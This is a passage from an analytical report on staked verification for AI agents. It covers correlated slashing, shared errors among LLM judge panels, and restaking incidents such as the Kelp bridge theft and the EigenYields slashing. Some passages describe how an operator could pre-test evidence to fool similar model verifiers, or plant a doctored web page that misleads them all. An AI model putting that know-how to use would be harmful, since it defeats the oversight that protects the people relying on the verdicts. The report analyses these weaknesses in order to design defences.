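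EigenCloud's *Unique Stake* goes further, saying that services face no risk from other services or their slashings. This is true of the stake each service can slash, but it overlooks weaknesses that the services' verifiers may share. If verifiers at five services run the same faulty program, all five services can lose their dedicated stake on the same day.

### Why penalties may rise with the number of faults

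When many verifiers lose stake at once from a shared cause, the event is called correlated slashing. Ethereum deliberately makes it more expensive. After a small initial penalty, it adds up all the stake slashed in roughly the 18 days before and after a validator's offence. The validator then loses three times that share of its own stake, up to the whole amount. For a validator with 32 ether, the second penalty works out as follows:

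| Share of all stake slashed in the period | Penalty | Ether lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 0.1 |
| 1% | 3% | about 1 |
| 10% | 30% | 9.6 |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 |

A single validator that signs two conflicting messages has probably misconfigured a machine. If a third of all validators do it together, they can get two conflicting versions of the ledger accepted, which is the attack that slashing exists to prevent. The rule takes little of the stake for an isolated violation and all of it for such an attack. It also gives stakers a reason to avoid the most popular software and hosting company, since a fault shared with many other validators would cost them more than one that affected only them.

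The multiplier of three matches Ethereum's threshold of one third. A service for AI agents could use 1/α in the same way, so that the penalty reaches 100 percent just when there are enough liars to win. In the running example, a verifier that gave a false verdict alone would lose a sixth of its $200,000 stake, about $33,000, and six that did so together would each lose all of it.

But the service would have to calculate the liars' share of the committee rather than of the whole pool. If it drew its ten verifiers from a pool of 1,000 and copied Ethereum's rule exactly, six liars who stole $1 million would make up 0.6 percent of the pool and lose 1.8 percent of their stakes, or $21,600 in total.

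The rule also treats honest verifiers with the same bug as if they had conspired. Ethereum's validators can reduce this risk by running different programs that follow the same protocol. EigenAI's verifiers have less choice, because byte-for-byte comparison requires the same model, software versions and type of processor. These requirements make a swapped output easy to prove, but they also make it likely that all the verifiers will share any fault found in one.

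### What verifiers have in common

When verifiers run the same software, a shared bug can be a far greater risk than their independent failures. Suppose each of ten verifiers has a 1 percent chance of giving a false verdict on a particular day because of a fault of its own. The chance that six or more do so on the same day is about one in five billion. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a bug in the program they all run, that bug is about five million times more likely to produce a false majority than the separate faults are.

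Many verifiers can also fail at once because they share a hosting company. Ten firms with different owners may rent machines in the same data centre. An outage there would usually stop verifiers from voting rather than make them vote falsely, but under EigenAI's published formula, an honest operator could still lose its stake if four of ten votes were missing.

Verifiers may also leave their signing keys with the same specialist firm, so a single break-in there could give a thief six votes. An operator can do similar damage by accidentally running the same keys on two machines, which can then sign conflicting messages for many accounts at once. Operational errors led to a batch of Ethereum slashings in September 2025.

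Such causes determine the size of the initial shock. If 30 percent of a restaking network's stake depends on one faulty program, a 10 percent margin doesn't guarantee any limit on the total loss. Guaranteeing that the loss stays below half of the stake would require a margin of at least 150 percent.

Drawing the committee at random doesn't help if every verifier in the pool runs the same program, because every committee will share that program's bugs.

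### Language models make the same mistakes

Verifiers who must judge whether an agent acted sensibly will probably ask a language model. Ruan and Zhang suggest using models from different companies so that verifiers don't all make the same mistakes, but this works less well than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

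Later studies estimate how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together, the panel's effective size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges, ρ, is above zero, adding judges cannot raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.39, a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

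In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured that correlation among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses. Their ten "open" judges were five small models with two prompts each, and their three frontier judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check product labels for online shops, reports the same measure for 21 combinations of model and prompt.

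| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models were right about 92 percent of the time, far more often than the open models, but they shared more of their mistakes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. This fits what Kim and colleagues found in older models, so better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

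Agreement among verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on about 9 percent of those. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. The best single model scored 71.8 percent, so the other eight added almost nothing. Some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was whatever most human raters chose, and the raters often disagreed. Disputes about an agent's investments would also be ambiguous.

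A panel's effective size measures how much evidence it provides, not how often its majority is right. Suppose each of ten verifiers misjudges 10 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, a majority of six or more would be wrong in about one case in 6,800. If the errors of every pair had a correlation of 0.39, the beta-binomial model puts this at about one case in 17, or 5.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single verifier.

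A dishonest operator could test its evidence on the same models beforehand, which would work much better than waiting for such cases. If all ten verifiers use similar models, evidence that fools one may win most of the votes, and the cost of corruption falls from $1.2 million to the cost of the tests. Slashing the verifiers afterwards would punish ten honest firms and cost the operator nothing. If the penalty rises with the number of faults, the firms would lose their whole stakes.

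Giving some judges' votes more weight doesn't remove the correlation between their errors. The established weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Varying the prompts didn't help much either. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style.

Mixing strong and weak models helps more, because they tend to fail on different questions. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier ones, the panel's effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But on those 400 questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier models from different companies. On 300 harder questions about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent right compared with 68.0 percent.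 A service would have to test panels on cases with known answers to find out which one suits its own disputes, and few such cases exist for questions like whether a "low-risk" fund was a sensible choice.

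## What has gone wrong in staking and restaking systems

Services rent restaked ether because verifiers can lose it, but for about a year verifiers on EigenLayer could not lose theirs. The system opened on Ethereum's main network in April 2024 with billions of dollars in deposits and no working slashing. Blockworks' *Restaking protocol EigenLayer heads to Ethereum mainnet* reported that the developers wanted to let the market "develop and stabilize" first. Services gained the power to slash on April 17, 2025. By then, 40 services were running and another 150 were in development, according to EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet*.

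If the ten verifiers in the running example had joined in 2024, they could have locked up their $2 million without putting any of it at risk. Someone bribing six of them would have had to compensate them only for lost fees and reputation. We therefore can't use attackers' behavior that year to judge whether slashing deters them.

The stake figures from that period are also hard to interpret, because people who couldn't yet lose their stake may have committed more than they would have if they could. Ian Unsworth of Kairos Research told Blockworks that if payments arrived before penalties, verifiers would probably support every service and then pull back once slashing began.

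Slashing is still optional: each service decides whether to use it, and each verifier decides whether to accept the service's rules. It is unclear how many services have switched it on. Even the two launch partners that EigenCloud featured, LayerZero and a data network started by the Ethereum company Infura, were using it only on test networks at the time. LayerZero's version, a verifier for messages between blockchains, took nearly seven more months to go live. A company that rents stake for its AI agent would need to find out how much of that stake a service can take, and under what rule.

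### A slashing that punished nobody

EigenLayer originally destroyed slashed funds. Since July 2025, a service has been able to send them to somebody instead, a feature EigenLayer calls redistribution. EigenCloud's *Redistribution is Live on Mainnet* suggests using it for lending, insurance and reimbursing users. The company in the running example would need a feature like this to recover its $1 million from the six dishonest verifiers.

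If a service redistributes slashed funds instead of destroying them, a thief who takes over the service can profit from slashing rather than only do damage. EigenCloud warns in its documentation that redistribution creates "an incentive to slash user funds". It currently excludes directly staked ether from redistribution but allows tokens that represent staked ether.

EigenYields worked as a verifier on EigenLayer, using stake that customers had entrusted to it. On March 29, 2026, it slashed those customers. According to *EigenYields Yield AVS slashed ~250M on March 29, 2026* (2026), a forum post by one of them, the firm set up its own service, slashed the stake through it and moved the proceeds to its own investment vaults. The published reason for the slashing was a link to the vaults' web page.

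The customer had $3,570 worth of stETH (about 1.52 tokens), a token that represents staked ether. Five weeks after the slashing, EigenLayer's website still showed the full amount as available, but the withdrawal paid almost nothing. A support worker quoted in the post confirmed that EigenYields had used slashing to move the money while the customer's withdrawal was still in its waiting period.

EigenYields appears to have replied that this was a planned allocation and promised withdrawals from May 12. According to the reply, the firm announced the plan on X on April 13, two weeks after the slashing. It is unclear whether customers got their money back or how much was involved in total. EigenYields' website put the total at "~250M" without naming a currency.

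This was only technically a slashing, since nobody had accused a verifier of wrongdoing. A larger stake would not have protected against it, because EigenYields would have had more to move. EigenLayer's dedicated stake did not protect against it either, because the verifier chooses which service to dedicate the stake to.

*ELIP-016*, a draft proposal, would delay redistributed funds by seven days. One commenter objected that customers aren't notified when their verifier loses stake, so they wouldn't know the seven days had started. The customer in the EigenYields case found out after 35 days.

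The episode exposes a gap in the usual calculation of the cost of corruption, which assumes that verifiers stake their own money. Suppose customers supplied each verifier's entire $200,000 stake in the running example, and the verifier keeps a tenth of a 5 percent yield as its fee, or $1,000 a year. If six verifiers approve the swapped address, their customers lose $1.2 million. Each verifier loses its $1,000 a year and gains about $167,000 from the theft.

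Customers could prevent this by choosing verifiers carefully and leaving bad ones, but they would have to act before the theft. A service could instead require each verifier to put up some of its own money and count only that money as a deterrent. The customers' money could still compensate a victim.

Verifiers of AI agents could face the same conflict of interest, because EigenAI's verifiers would receive part of any stake they voted to slash.

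### The theft from Kelp's bridge

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a liquid restaking token that people can use on more than 20 blockchains. When holders move rsETH off Ethereum, a bridge contract keeps the original tokens and the holders receive matching ones on the other blockchain. The contract releases the originals when the matching tokens come back, but it can't read data on the other blockchain, so it relies on a verifier to confirm their return.

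Kelp's bridge used a messaging system from a company called LayerZero, which lets each application choose its verifiers and how many must agree. Kelp required only one, which LayerZero ran. LayerZero calls each verifier a "Decentralized Verifier Network", but LayerZero held all the signing keys for this one.

On April 18, 2026, that verifier confirmed a transfer from Unichain, another blockchain, that had never taken place. The bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, to an attacker. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) put the loss at roughly 18 percent of all rsETH in circulation. Kelp paused its contracts 46 minutes later. Over the next ten minutes, the attacker twice tried and failed to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $100 million.

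LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the intrusion to March 6, when somebody tricked one of its developers into downloading malicious code. The attacker used the developer's login to reach the servers that gave the verifier data from other blockchains, and altered the software on two of them. Those two servers then sent false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. On the day of the theft, the attacker also flooded an outside data provider with traffic, which left the verifier with only the two altered servers. The verifier then signed the false message with its genuine keys, which the attacker never had.

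Two security firms that LayerZero hired attributed the attack to North Korea with high confidence.

The failure was in the bridge, not the restaking contracts. OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits smart contracts, wrote that every contract involved had worked as designed. No EigenLayer service gave a false verdict, and the attacker did not take EigenLayer's deposits. Accounts of the theft mention restaking because the stolen token represents restaked ether.

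### How the loss spread to Aave

Aave, a lending system, accepted rsETH as collateral, so the attacker could borrow against the stolen tokens without having to find buyers for them. The attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH and borrowed about $190 million in ether, leaving the lenders with collateral that might not cover the loans.

How much they stood to lose depended on how Kelp divided the loss. The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026) gives Aave's two estimates:

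| Who absorbs Kelp's loss | Fall in the value of their rsETH | Aave's bad debt |
|---|---|---|
| All holders equally | 15.12% | $123.7 million |
| Only holders outside Ethereum | 73.54% | $230.1 million |

Aave had a $54 million reserve for bad debts in ether, which would have covered less than half of the first estimate. The reserve would not have applied under the second estimate.

People who had lent ether on Aave were therefore exposed to the failure of Kelp's bridge, even if they had never used it. Models of how losses spread through restaking networks leave out losses that spread through a token another system accepts as collateral. A service for AI agents that accepted rsETH as stake would have been exposed in the same way. A 73.54 percent fall in the token's value would have reduced the amount six verifiers stood to lose from $1.2 million to about $318,000.

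Other companies eventually covered the shortfall. DeFi United, a group led by Aave, had raised more than $300 million by early May. LayerZero put in 10,000 ether, half as a gift and half as a loan to Aave. The governing body of Arbitrum, another blockchain, voted to hand over 30,766 frozen ether, and a judge let the transfer go ahead over the objections of people with legal claims against North Korea.

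Parameter's *Kelp DAO finalizes rsETH recovery following $293M North Korean hack* reports that the last of about 116,000 replacement rsETH reached the bridge on May 25, which left the token fully backed again. Holders seem to have recovered their backing within about five weeks because contributors paid for it, though no slashing rule required them to. A small company whose agent sent $1 million to the wrong address would be unlikely to get similar help.

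### Who chose a single verifier

LayerZero at first blamed Kelp. Its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, called the theft "a direct consequence" of relying on one verifier, and the company said it had advised Kelp to use more. Kelp replied that LayerZero's own documentation described the single-verifier setting, that it was the default for new bridges, and that LayerZero had confirmed it was appropriate when Kelp expanded to other networks. Kelp also cited an analysis that found 47 percent of roughly 2,665 active LayerZero applications used the same setting.

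On May 8, LayerZero admitted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers and that it hadn't kept track of what the verifier was securing, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). Ten days later, LayerZero's incident report added that Kelp had once required two verifiers and had reduced the number to one. Kelp maintained that LayerZero had approved the setting, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*, and moved its bridge to a competitor, Chainlink.

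If Kelp did drop a second verifier, it can't say it merely kept the default. But LayerZero ran the servers that the attacker altered, and it went on signing alone for a bridge that held hundreds of millions of dollars. Either company could have prevented the theft by insisting on a second verifier.

Code audits would probably not have caught the problem. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out that the number of verifiers was a setting, and auditors normally examine code. The same could easily happen with AI agents, because each request in *ERC-8004*'s validation registry names a single verifier, and the people who rely on the registry have to set any further requirements themselves.

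### The verifier probably had nothing to lose

Establishing whether the verifier had any stake takes some work. *LayerZero x EigenLayer* (Mitch, 2024) announced that LayerZero's own verifier would be the first to accept stake under a new scheme with EigenLayer. People could deposit ether, EIGEN or LayerZero's token, ZRO. If the verifier confirmed a false message, other verifiers would check it, and ZRO holders could veto the slashing. But EigenLayer had no slashing in October 2024.

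Lemauf and Esau (2025) record in *EigenLayer DVN* that the security firm Zellic was still reviewing the slashing contract in September 2025. Two months later, Kram (2025) presented the scheme's "first implementation" in *Introducing EigenZero*. It was a separate verifier called EigenZero, with $5 million of slashable ZRO. EigenZero worked on Ethereum, Avalanche and BNB Chain, but not on Unichain, where the false message supposedly came from.

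The verifier that Kelp used probably had no stake that anyone could slash. LayerZero's incident report describes it as a set of company servers with company keys, and mentions neither stake nor slashing. The 2024 announcement suggests that the verifier was meant to have stake, but if it had received any that a service could slash, EigenZero would not have been the first verifier with slashable stake.

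LayerZero didn't choose to lie, so a bigger penalty for lying would not have changed what its servers reported. The theft is therefore not a case of slashing failing to deter an attacker. It does show what happens when a verifier with no stake guards a large sum, but the lack of stake doesn't explain the theft.

### What stake could have done for Kelp

Stake might have helped as insurance. Under EigenZero's rules, anyone can file a claim by posting a bond of 10 ether, and a valid claim entitles the people affected to compensation from the slashed ZRO. A five-member council, which includes EigenCloud and Zellic, must approve the slashing. The rules cover incorrect messages as well as malicious ones, so an honest verifier that was deceived would still have to pay.

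Even if EigenZero had secured the Unichain route, its $5 million stake in ZRO would have covered 1.7 percent of the loss. The payout might have been smaller, because the price of ZRO could fall after a theft from a LayerZero bridge. EigenCloud's *EigenZero* describes an 11-day period for challenges, but messages take effect without waiting for it to end, so the attacker would have had the money long before the council met.

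Full coverage would have required $292 million of stake. At the running example's rate of an extra 1 percent a year, that would cost $2.9 million annually. Stakers would accept that rate only if they thought a theft on this scale would happen less than once in a hundred years. If they expected one every twenty years, they would need 5 percent, or $14.6 million a year, to break even.

Other precautions look cheaper. A second verifier with a separate data source would have refused to confirm the transfer, unless the attacker had deceived it at the same time, but one that relied on the same servers would have signed too. LayerZero now refuses to act as the only verifier and requires its own verifier to compare data from several independent providers.

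A limit on withdrawals would have reduced the loss without any extra verifier. If the bridge had released no more than 5,000 rsETH an hour, the attacker could have taken about $12.5 million before the pause. Runtime Verification suggests such automatic limits for bridges and lenders. They reduce the profit from corruption, π, and in this case reducing π would have been far easier than raising the stake to match it.

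A delay before large releases could have worked too, because Kelp's emergency team could overrule the verifier. The team stopped both later attempts. With an hour's delay, it could also have stopped the first, if it had noticed the pending release as quickly as it noticed the completed theft.

An outsider could deceive AI verifiers in the same way, for instance with a doctored web page that gives all ten the same false address. If the rules punish wrong verdicts regardless of intent, the company can recover its $1 million from the $2 million the verifiers staked, but the attacker keeps the money and loses no stake.

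### Duplicate keys on Ethereum

Ethereum's own slashing has a longer record than EigenLayer's, and one of its largest recent cases involved no dishonesty. On September 10, 2025, a cluster of 39 validators lost stake because their keys were active in two places at once. This was a staking penalty rather than a restaking one, since the stake secured Ethereum's ledger and no other service was involved in the penalty.

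The validators belonged to Ankr, a company that stakes ether for customers, and used SSV, a network that divides the work of one validator among several machines. According to SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025), Ankr mistakenly started a second copy of the validators outside SSV during maintenance. The two copies signed conflicting messages, which Ethereum punishes by slashing. Ankr shut down the machines within half an hour of the first slashing.

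About an hour and a half earlier, another validator on the network had lost stake for the same offence. SSV Labs found only one of the two signatures in its logs and concluded that the other had come from elsewhere. According to a report on the news site Cryptonewz (2025), investigators suspected that this validator, which had moved from another provider two months before, was also running on a second setup.

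Slashing worked as designed, in that Ethereum detected the offence and imposed the penalty without a vote, a council or a challenger's bond. But two signatures prove only that somebody used a key twice, not which machine signed or why, so a careless technician and a thief with a stolen key incur the same penalty. Ankr or its customers lost money, and a larger stake would have increased the loss without preventing the offence.

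The penalty that grows with the number of offenders was very small. If all 40 validators had the standard 32 ether, they held about 0.004 percent of Ethereum's stake. The penalty takes three times that share of each validator's stake, or roughly 0.004 ether, so nearly all the loss came from the fixed initial penalty and from missed rewards and inactivity afterwards.

A service for AI agents could automatically punish a verifier that signed both "match" and "no match" for the same job, but not one that signed a single false verdict. It would also need to warn verifiers that running a backup machine to avoid missing votes could lead them to sign conflicting verdicts.

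### An accounting flaw and a broken price

Stakers can also lose more than the rules seem to require. EigenLayer and Ethereum can both slash the same ether, and the total loss may depend on when EigenLayer records Ethereum's penalty. *Unraveling a Curious Edge Case in EigenLayer's Slashing Accounting*, written by EllipticPoint for the security firm Sigma Prime, gives an example.

A staker has one validator with 32 ether. A service slashes 75 percent, which leaves 8 ether. Ethereum then takes 16 ether from the validator, and the staker adds a second validator with another 32. The two possible orders of the last steps give different totals:

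| Order of steps | Calculation | Ether left |
|---|---|---|
| Report Ethereum's penalty, then add the second validator | 8 × 1/2 + 32 | 36 |
| Add the second validator, then report the penalty | (8 + 32) × 3/4 | 30 |

In the first case, EigenLayer's contracts treat the 16 ether as half of a 32-ether balance. In the second, they treat it as a quarter of 64 ether, but they also apply that quarter to the new deposit. The staker ends up with less than the 32 ether just added, even though nobody slashed the second validator.

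EigenLayer kept the calculation and attributed it to the delay before Ethereum's penalties reach its contracts. EllipticPoint sees one benefit, that stakers have a reason to report penalties promptly. Nobody has reported a loss from the flaw. A loss would take an unusual sequence of events, and an attentive staker can avoid it, but the flaw makes the risk of restaking harder to price.

The price of a restaking token can also collapse when nobody has lost any stake. In April 2024, ezETH, a liquid restaking token issued by Renzo, briefly traded far below the value of the ether behind it. Renzo didn't yet let holders exchange the token for ether, so anyone who wanted to get rid of it had to find a buyer. The fall in price forced the sale of ezETH that some traders had put up as collateral for loans.

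A service whose verifiers had staked ezETH would have lost some of its protection when the token's price fell, even though no verifier had misbehaved and EigenLayer couldn't have slashed one anyway. A brief fall does little to weaken deterrence if the price is likely to recover before any slashing. It matters more for compensation, because a victim who has to sell slashed tokens during the fall gets less for them.

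### No known bribe

None of these events involved a bribe to staked verifiers. The attacker deceived LayerZero's verifier, EigenYields acted on its own account, and Ankr made a mistake. People did offer bribes to staked jurors in the Kleros trial, and some UMA voters had bets on the questions they decided, but the Kleros jurors were voting on pictures and the UMA voters on prediction markets.

The record is too thin to show that slashing has deterred bribers. EigenLayer's verifiers had no stake at risk before April 2025, it is unclear how many have had much at risk since, and the verifier in the largest theft probably had no stake. It is also hard to find a case in which an EigenLayer service slashed a verifier for a false verdict. The threat of slashing may deter bribers even if it has never been carried out, but outsiders cannot tell whether bribers are deterred or just uninterested.

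Some bribes may also have gone unnoticed. A verifier that takes money to approve one bad result can call it an error, and a successful P + ε bribe leaves no payment to trace because the briber owes money only if the attack fails. If a verifier is judging an AI agent's private work, outsiders might not even learn that the verdict was false.

The record suggests that thieves with other ways to steal haven't needed to bribe anyone. LayerZero's report links the group behind the Kelp theft to the $1.5 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, which also began with an intrusion at a supplier. Earlier in April 2026, attackers took $285 million from the trading system Drift after spending weeks manipulating the people who approved its transactions. Such attackers would have little reason to change their methods if verifiers had more stake, because the verifiers would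 lose it, not the attackers.

| Event | What failed | Who lost money | Was stake slashed? | Would more stake have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenLayer before April 17, 2025 | Services couldn't slash | No known victims | No | No, because none of it was at risk |
| ezETH, April 2024 | The token's market price | Sellers and some borrowers | No | No |
| Ethereum, September 10, 2025 (staking) | Ankr's handling of keys | Ankr or its customers | Yes, 39 validators, plus one in a separate case | No |
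| EigenYields, March 29, 2026 | Control over who could slash | Customers, at least for a time | Yes, but not for misconduct | No, it would have increased the loss |
| Kelp, April 18, 2026 | The data behind a single verifier | Contributors to the rescue | No sign of it | As compensation, but not as a deterrent |
| EigenLayer's accounting flaw | The order of two calculations | No reported victims | Only in an example | No |

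## Whether bonded oversight can keep up with the value agents control

The company in the running example has $1 million at risk, and its verifiers have staked $2 million. If agents come to control much larger sums, the stake has to grow too, and somebody has to pay the people who lock it up.

### The yearly price of enough stake

A service needs a total stake, S, of at least π/α for the cost of corruption, αS, to match the profit from it, π. If stakers want a yearly return of r, that stake costs rπ/α a year. In the running example, six of ten votes decide the outcome, so α is 0.6 and the service needs about $1.67 of stake for every dollar at risk.

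| Value at risk at one time | Stake needed | Yearly price at 1% | At 2.6% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $16,667 | $167 | $433 | $833 |
| $1 million | $1.67 million | $16,667 | $43,333 | $83,333 |
| $1 billion | $1.67 billion | $16.7 million | $43.3 million | $83.3 million |

Restakers might accept 1 percent because they keep their Ethereum rewards. People who took their ether out of Ethereum staking to back a verifier would want at least 2.6 percent, roughly what staking paid in August 2026, according to *이더리움 스테이킹 50%서 보상 전액 소각 초안 등장* (채, 2026). The draft discussed in that article would cut the staking reward to 1.2 percent. Owners of dollars might want 5 percent. None of these prices includes a safety margin or the cost of checking.

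The value at risk at one moment can be far smaller than the yearly volume. An agent that moves $1 million a day moves $365 million a year, but if each verdict is beyond dispute within a day, only $1 million is ever at risk. The same stake can back each transfer in turn. If the stake is never idle, its price for one $1 million transfer depends on how long it must stay behind the verdict:

| Time until the verdict is beyond dispute | Price at 1% | Price at 5% |
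|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.90 | $9.50 |
| 1 day | $46 | $228 |
| 14 days | $639 | $3,196 |
| 1 year | $16,667 | $83,333 |

Suppose a service charges 0.01 percent of the value of each action, or $100 per $1 million. If the stake costs 1 percent a year, the fees cover that cost when the value at risk turns over at least 167 times a year, or about once every two days. If the stake costs 5 percent a year, the value has to turn over more than twice a day. The required turnover is the same for $10,000 and $1 billion, because the fee and the cost of the stake both grow in proportion to the sum.

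The company in the example is expensive to serve on these terms. If it makes one $1 million transfer a month and nobody else uses the stake in between, each transfer has to bring in $1,389. For small actions, checking costs more than the stake. At 1 percent a year, a single $1 re-run costs more than holding the stake for a day for any action below about $22,000.

### How much restaked money there is and what it earns

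Two totals for restaked assets from autumn 2026 look hard to reconcile. *Restaking después de la fiebre ¿Qué queda de EigenLayer?* (Maldonado, 2026) gave $10 billion for October 19, while CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* gave $6.81 billion for November 25. InsideBitcoins' *Restaking protocols by Value Locked* breaks down the October figure using data from DefiLlama, which counts deposits in blockchain applications. Of $9.85 billion on October 20, $6.22 billion was in EigenCloud (formerly EigenLayer) and $3.33 billion was in Babylon, which works with bitcoin.

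The table combines these totals with DefiLlama's own figures for EigenCloud.

| Date | EigenCloud | All restaking |
|---|---|---|
| August 14, 2025 (EigenCloud's peak) | $22.06 billion | |
| October 20, 2026 | $6.19 billion | $9.85 billion |
| November 13, 2026 | $4.99 billion | $8.05 billion |
| November 25, 2026 | $4.25 billion | $6.81 billion |
| December 2, 2026 | $4.18 billion | $4.71 billion |

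EigenCloud's deposits lost 31 percent of their value between October 20 and November 25, while ether's price fell 32 percent. The deposits were therefore worth about 2.6 million ether on both dates, so few stakers can have left. But after November 25, about $2 billion outside EigenCloud disappeared from the overall total within a week. It is unclear whether people withdrew the money or the two totals cover different systems.

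Protecting $1 billion at one time would take 40 percent of the assets in EigenCloud on December 2. All of those assets could protect about $2.5 billion, and even that estimate is too high, because a service can slash only the stake that verifiers have dedicated to it.

In November 2026, restakers earned rewards at a rate of about 0.05 percent a year on their deposits. DefiLlama records these rewards as EigenCloud's fees, which fell from $18.99 million in January 2025 to $163,366 that month. The fees probably include incentives, which are tokens handed out to attract users. In the 30 days to December 2, fees came to $171,086 and incentives to $164,304, so if the fees do include incentives, services paid only about $7,000 for the use of more than $4 billion.

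Stakers probably accept as little as 0.05 percent because they don't expect anyone to slash them, and a new service that did slash would have to pay more. At 0.05 percent, enough stake for $1 million at risk would cost about $833 a year. Maldonado reports that ether.fi, which made its name in restaking, is abandoning that business.

### When ether falls and the company's dollars don't

Ether traded at $2,689 on October 6, 2026, according to *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity* (Thompson, 2026). By November 25 it had fallen 39 percent to $1,639. Suppose each of the ten verifiers in the running example staked $200,000 of ether on the first date. An attacker who controlled six of them would then have lost $1.2 million in stake to steal $1 million. Seven weeks later, without any verifier misbehaving or withdrawing stake, the same six stakes would have been worth about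 $731,000, and the theft would have made a profit of about $269,000.

To stay safe through that fall, the service would have needed $2.73 million of stake at the start instead of $1.67 million. The larger stake would have cost about $27,300 a year. The service could also ask verifiers for more ether after such a fall, but their own holdings would have just lost 39 percent of their value.

Deb and colleagues recommend that insurance pay out in the currency of the loss, which for this company is dollars. Dollar tokens earn no Ethereum rewards, so their owners might want the full 5 percent, or $83,333 a year. On these figures, ether with a large margin is cheaper unless the service must survive a fall of more than 80 percent in ether's price. Stakers also cannot switch from ether to dollars immediately. Thompson reports that validators with more than $2 billion of ether were waiting to leave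 Ethereum in October.

EIGEN, EigenLayer's own token, has done much worse. It traded at $0.11 in early December, 98 percent below its December 2024 peak. DefiLlama values all the EIGEN in circulation at about $113 million and the staked part at $30.5 million. Forking EIGEN is supposed to be the last resort against false verdicts that code can't prove. If an attack requires 60 percent of the staked tokens, the attackers would risk about $18 million, which would not deter a $1 billion theft.

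### How much money agents handle

Measured totals for the money that AI agents handle are hard to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance by contributors from insurers, AI companies and universities, projects that agents will handle trillions of dollars in transactions by 2030.

If bonded verification covered $3 trillion in transactions a year and each dollar were at risk for one day, $8.2 billion would be at risk at any time. The stake would have to be $13.7 billion, more than three times what EigenCloud holds. At an annual cost of 1 percent, that stake would cost $137 million a year, less than 0.005 percent of the transaction volume, so modest fees could pay for it.

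If each dollar is at risk for 14 days, however, the stake must be about $192 billion. All the ether staked to secure Ethereum, 43.8 million at the last count, was worth about $72 billion at the November 25 price. The time it takes to expose a false verdict therefore matters at least as much as the amount of money agents handle.

### Caps, delays and smaller transfers

The company can reduce what an attacker could take instead of raising more stake. If its contract releases no more than $100,000 a day, and somebody exposes a false verdict within a day, π falls to $100,000 and a stake of $167,000 is enough. But the cap would limit the loss just as well with no stake, because even if all ten verifiers lied, the company could lose only $100,000 before somebody noticed. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurance's Key Role for AI Agents* describes a similar limit in ordinary finance, where a bank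 gives an agent a payment token that restricts the agent's spending.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes using tests to limit the total penalties on the contracts an agent may hold at once. The tests measure how well the agent follows its instructions, whether it rejects invented facts, and whether it responds properly to pressure in ethical dilemmas. The worst of the three results determines the agent's tier, which sets its limit. Scores decay with time, so an agent that nobody retests drops to a lower tier.

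Baxi proves that an agent's exposure can't exceed its ceiling, but that follows from enforcing the ceiling and would be true whatever the tests measured. The proof also defines exposure as the penalties written into contracts, so an agent with a $1,000 penalty in its contract could still send $1 million to the wrong address.

A delay lowers π if somebody other than the verifiers can stop the payment. Suppose the company's treasurer reviews each transfer during the 24-hour window and catches 90 percent of the false ones. An attacker who loses the stake either way can then expect to gain only $100,000 from a $1 million transfer, so $167,000 of stake is again enough. Most of the protection in this case comes from the treasurer's review. Holding the $1 million for a day also costs the company $137 at 5 percent a year, three times what restakers charge for a day's stake.

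The company could also send ten transfers of $100,000. If it waits a day after each one, until the verdict can no longer be disputed, only $100,000 is at risk at a time. If it sends all ten at once, six corrupt verifiers can approve them all. Splitting helps when stake is scarce, but it doesn't reduce the total cost of the stake, because $167,000 for ten days costs the same $46 as $1.67 million for one day. It also requires ten checks instead of one, and some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be split.

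Bonded verification could still be useful for payments above a cap. A fixed limit of $100,000 blocks a genuine $1 million payment as well as a theft, so the company could let routine payments through under the cap and use staked verifiers for the exceptions, which would need the full stake.

### Deposits that pay the victim

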